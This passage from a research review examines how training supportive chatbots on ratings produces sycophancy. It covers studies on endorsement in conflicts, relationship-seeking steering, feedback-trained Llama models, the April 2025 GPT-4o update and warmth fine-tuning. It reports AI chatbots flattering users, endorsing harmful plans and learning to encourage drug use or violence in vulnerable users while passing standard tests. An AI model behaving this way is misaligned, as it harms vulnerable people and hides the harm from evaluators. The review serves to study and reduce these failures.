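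In the preference datasets, raters favoured replies that acknowledged feelings and hedged, which may be kind or at least harmless. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in framing, so the datasets don't show that raters also favoured replies that accept a doubtful premise.

DPO can also reduce validation if the preference labels change. *ELEPHANT* includes an experiment on Llama-3-8B in which the preferred reply was validating if human commenters had validated the user and non-validating if they had not. On advice requests, the model's validation rate went from 59 percentage points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Training the model not to accept the user's framing made little difference, and its rate of accepting it went from 30 points above the human rate to 32. Learning when to question the user's account seems to be much harder for a chatbot than learning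 to stop saying "that's understandable".

### What endorsement does to people in a conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) used three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants to test how sycophantic AI affects people.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The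 table shows how much endorsement changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

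People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Training on the participants' ratings would push a chatbot towards endorsing users.

Tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship. This supports separating warmth from approval. On this evidence, a chatbot could respond with any amount of warmth to the student's dread of telling their parents, provided it doesn't also say that lying was fine. Participants rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but endorsement still affected their judgement just as much.

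The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore combine the effect of endorsement with the effect of disapproval, and some of the gap in rated quality may come from people disliking criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew whether the participant had been in the wrong, so some may have been right not to apologise. The study also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know how the relationships turned out.

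### Liking and wellbeing over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The versions differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. The researchers varied this with a steering vector, a pattern they added to the model's internal activations as it wrote. Adding the full vector produced the most relationship-seeking version, subtracting it produced the least, and smaller amounts produced the versions in between. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

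| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, out of 100 | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was, out of 100 | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was, out of 100 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, out of 100 | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future, out of 100 | +5.8 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 |
| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.04 (not significant) |

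First-session ratings overstated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions. People found them 11 points more engaging at first, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session, as users tired of them and warmed to the other versions. Meanwhile, users' sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, which researchers also see in addiction. They estimate that one additional person developed signs of dependency for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

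Engagement and attachment both peaked when the researchers added half the vector, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less. The typical model released in 2025 behaved as if it had a little over a quarter of the vector added, so ordinary chatbots are fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment.

How much people liked a version did not predict a benefit to their health, but the results don't show that people prefer what harms them. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out anything but a very small average effect in either direction. Among the participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

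The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy. After a month, those who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy. A non-randomised comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about policy helped a little and talking about emotions made no difference.

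The participants were members of the general public who followed a set schedule and used a general-purpose model with no therapeutic training. People who come to a supportive chatbot in distress may gain more from it, as Therabot's users did, or become more attached to it. Relationship-seeking also differs from empathy. The question about the student's parents is empathetic without claiming lived experience or suggesting that the chatbot will miss the student.

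### Training on a thumbs-up

Companies can collect ratings from their own users for free. The previous section suggested that these users, who receive the replies themselves, may be better raters than outsiders, who tend to misjudge how a reply feels. But users can also give a chatbot high ratings for telling them what they want to hear.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In its therapy-like setting, a user tells the chatbot about a strong temptation, such as returning to drug use. A language model playing the user then gives the reply a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these ratings with KTO, collected new ratings for the updated model's replies, and repeated the process.

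They designed some users to reward encouragement, so in one sense the result was built in. But Llama had already been through safety training, and at first it rarely encouraged harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, it was supporting users' plans to take drugs, steal or be violent.

The result was more worrying when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate replies. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with a description of the user, and the vulnerable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. In the RLVER experiments by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, where the first message gave only a weak clue to what the user wanted, the chatbot became more approving of everyone. Better information about users may therefore concentrate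 the harm on fewer people, where an average score won't reveal it. The version trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model when Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Two safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in general safety data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when this data made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but borderline conversations passed the filter, and the chatbot could still learn from them to encourage users.

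Early experiments with a form of expert iteration, essentially repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, gave similar results. Switching from preference training to SFT on the highest-rated replies wouldn't solve the problem, because both methods would learn from the same misleading ratings. No real users took part, so the study shows what training can do with such ratings but not how often people would give them.

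### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains these models with SFT on good replies, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

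The ratings may not be the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison between versions with and without the ratings signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings.

The testing, like the training, relied partly on users' approval, and measuring approval again can't reveal that a reward based partly on it is misleading. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks. The company trusted the users' response and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

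The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. It then said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early in order to give feedback.

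At the time, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't part of its launch process either. By October, OpenAI was having clinicians rate replies for emotional reliance, as described in the previous section.

### Warmth can reduce accuracy without preference training

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained warmth entirely through SFT. The resulting loss of reliability is evidence against concluding from the GPT-4o update that preference training causes sycophancy and SFT is the safer choice.

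Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 messages to sound like a close, supportive friend. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged and checked a sample of 50. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o itself, and all five made more mistakes afterwards.

| Test | What it covers | Average rise in error rate, in percentage points |
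|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common false beliefs | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase in its detailed results is 7.4 points. The effect was larger in the kind of conversation a supportive chatbot has. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

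*Nature* published the study in April 2026. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) likewise says the study found that warm models make more factual errors and agree more often with false beliefs. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models will say that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

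Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they fine-tuned two of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and maths tests, apart from a drop in Llama-8B's general knowledge. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in the prompt, without training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

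These results also complicate the finding that a warm tone did no harm in the conflict experiments. The researchers changed only the tone of each reply in those experiments, but training a chatbot to sound warmer may also change what it says.

One possible reason that models make more mistakes after training on warm, factually correct replies is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on human writing associates warmth with agreement. SFT on warm replies would then strengthen both. Preference training may have created or reinforced that association, because all five models had been through it or similar training before the experiment. The study shows that a developer can make a chatbot less reliable without using preference pairs, but it doesn't rule out earlier preference training as a contributing cause.

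In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied that question using three open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The table gives the models' average scores on *ELEPHANT*, where a higher score means more social sycophancy.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
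| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores by 27 to 35 points, while preference training raised or lowered them by at most 4. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, by 4.2 points on average. So the preference for validation in general datasets hardly showed up in these models, though in theory it could have grown into a large effect.

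The jump after SFT is partly due to what *ELEPHANT* counts, because a model that has just learned to answer like an assistant will acknowledge feelings more often. The researchers also had to prompt the untuned models differently, which complicates the comparison. SFT reduced sycophancy in all three models on another benchmark, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. SFT data may also include replies from preference-trained models, as ExTES does, so the stages are less separate than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues tested general assistants and not a chatbot trained on ratings from people seeking comfort, whose preference for approval could be much stronger.

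Preference pairs could help train a supportive chatbot not to accept users' mistakes. A developer could pair a warm, correct reply with an equally warm one that accepts the user's mistake, and mark the second as rejected.

### Choosing labels that come closer to benefit

Expert labels are the most obvious alternative to users' ratings, and OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that its user trial missed. But experts often disagree when the question is broad, as the six clinicians who compared therapeutic replies did. The three expert annotators who checked *ELEPHANT*'s judge reached a kappa of at least 0.70 on each of its three features, after discussing their disagreements in a pilot round. Experts are therefore likely to be more useful for answering specific questions, such as whether a reply approves of a lie or misses a danger, than for judging which reply is better overall.

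Narrow questions also limit paternalism, because the expert checks for one particular fault and leaves the student to judge how the reply feels. A developer could combine the two judgements through multi-objective training, or reject any reply that fails the expert's check. Neither the student nor the expert can be sure from one message whether telling the parents would be wise.

Another option is to ask users for ratings later. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, waiting until the twentieth session would have cut the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement by 62% but not eliminated it. Asking people then whether they wanted to keep using AI companions could have been even more misleading, because that desire had grown without any benefit to their health.

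Asking a different question might have achieved more than waiting longer to ask. Participants rated the two kinds of AI as almost equally helpful throughout the month, so a reward based on helpfulness would have given relationship-seeking no advantage. Such a reward wouldn't work everywhere, since Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement raised the perceived quality of the reply as well as people's trust in the AI. After a conflict, it might be better to ask later whether the person had talked to the other side and how it went.

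The most direct measure is whether people are better off, and both research groups call on developers to look beyond short-term satisfaction. But a single reply has little effect on someone's health over a month, and many other things affect it too. A simple trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the gap between emotional and policy conversations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take only about 175 per group. Adjusting for people's health at the start reduces these numbers, as it did in the month-long trial, but no developer could run a trial for each of 30,000 preference pairs. Even a clear result wouldn't show which replies over the four weeks had helped.

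Outcome trials are better suited to testing the labels. A developer could train two copies of a chatbot on the same pairs of replies, one labelled by users' immediate choices and the other by users' choices after experts had ruled out specific faults. Following several hundred people with each copy for a month could reveal a moderate difference in their wellbeing. If the second copy helped people more, the developer could keep using its labelling method instead of waiting a month to assess each new reply. Studies of supportive chatbots have so far compared training methods in detail, but none has compared labels in this way.
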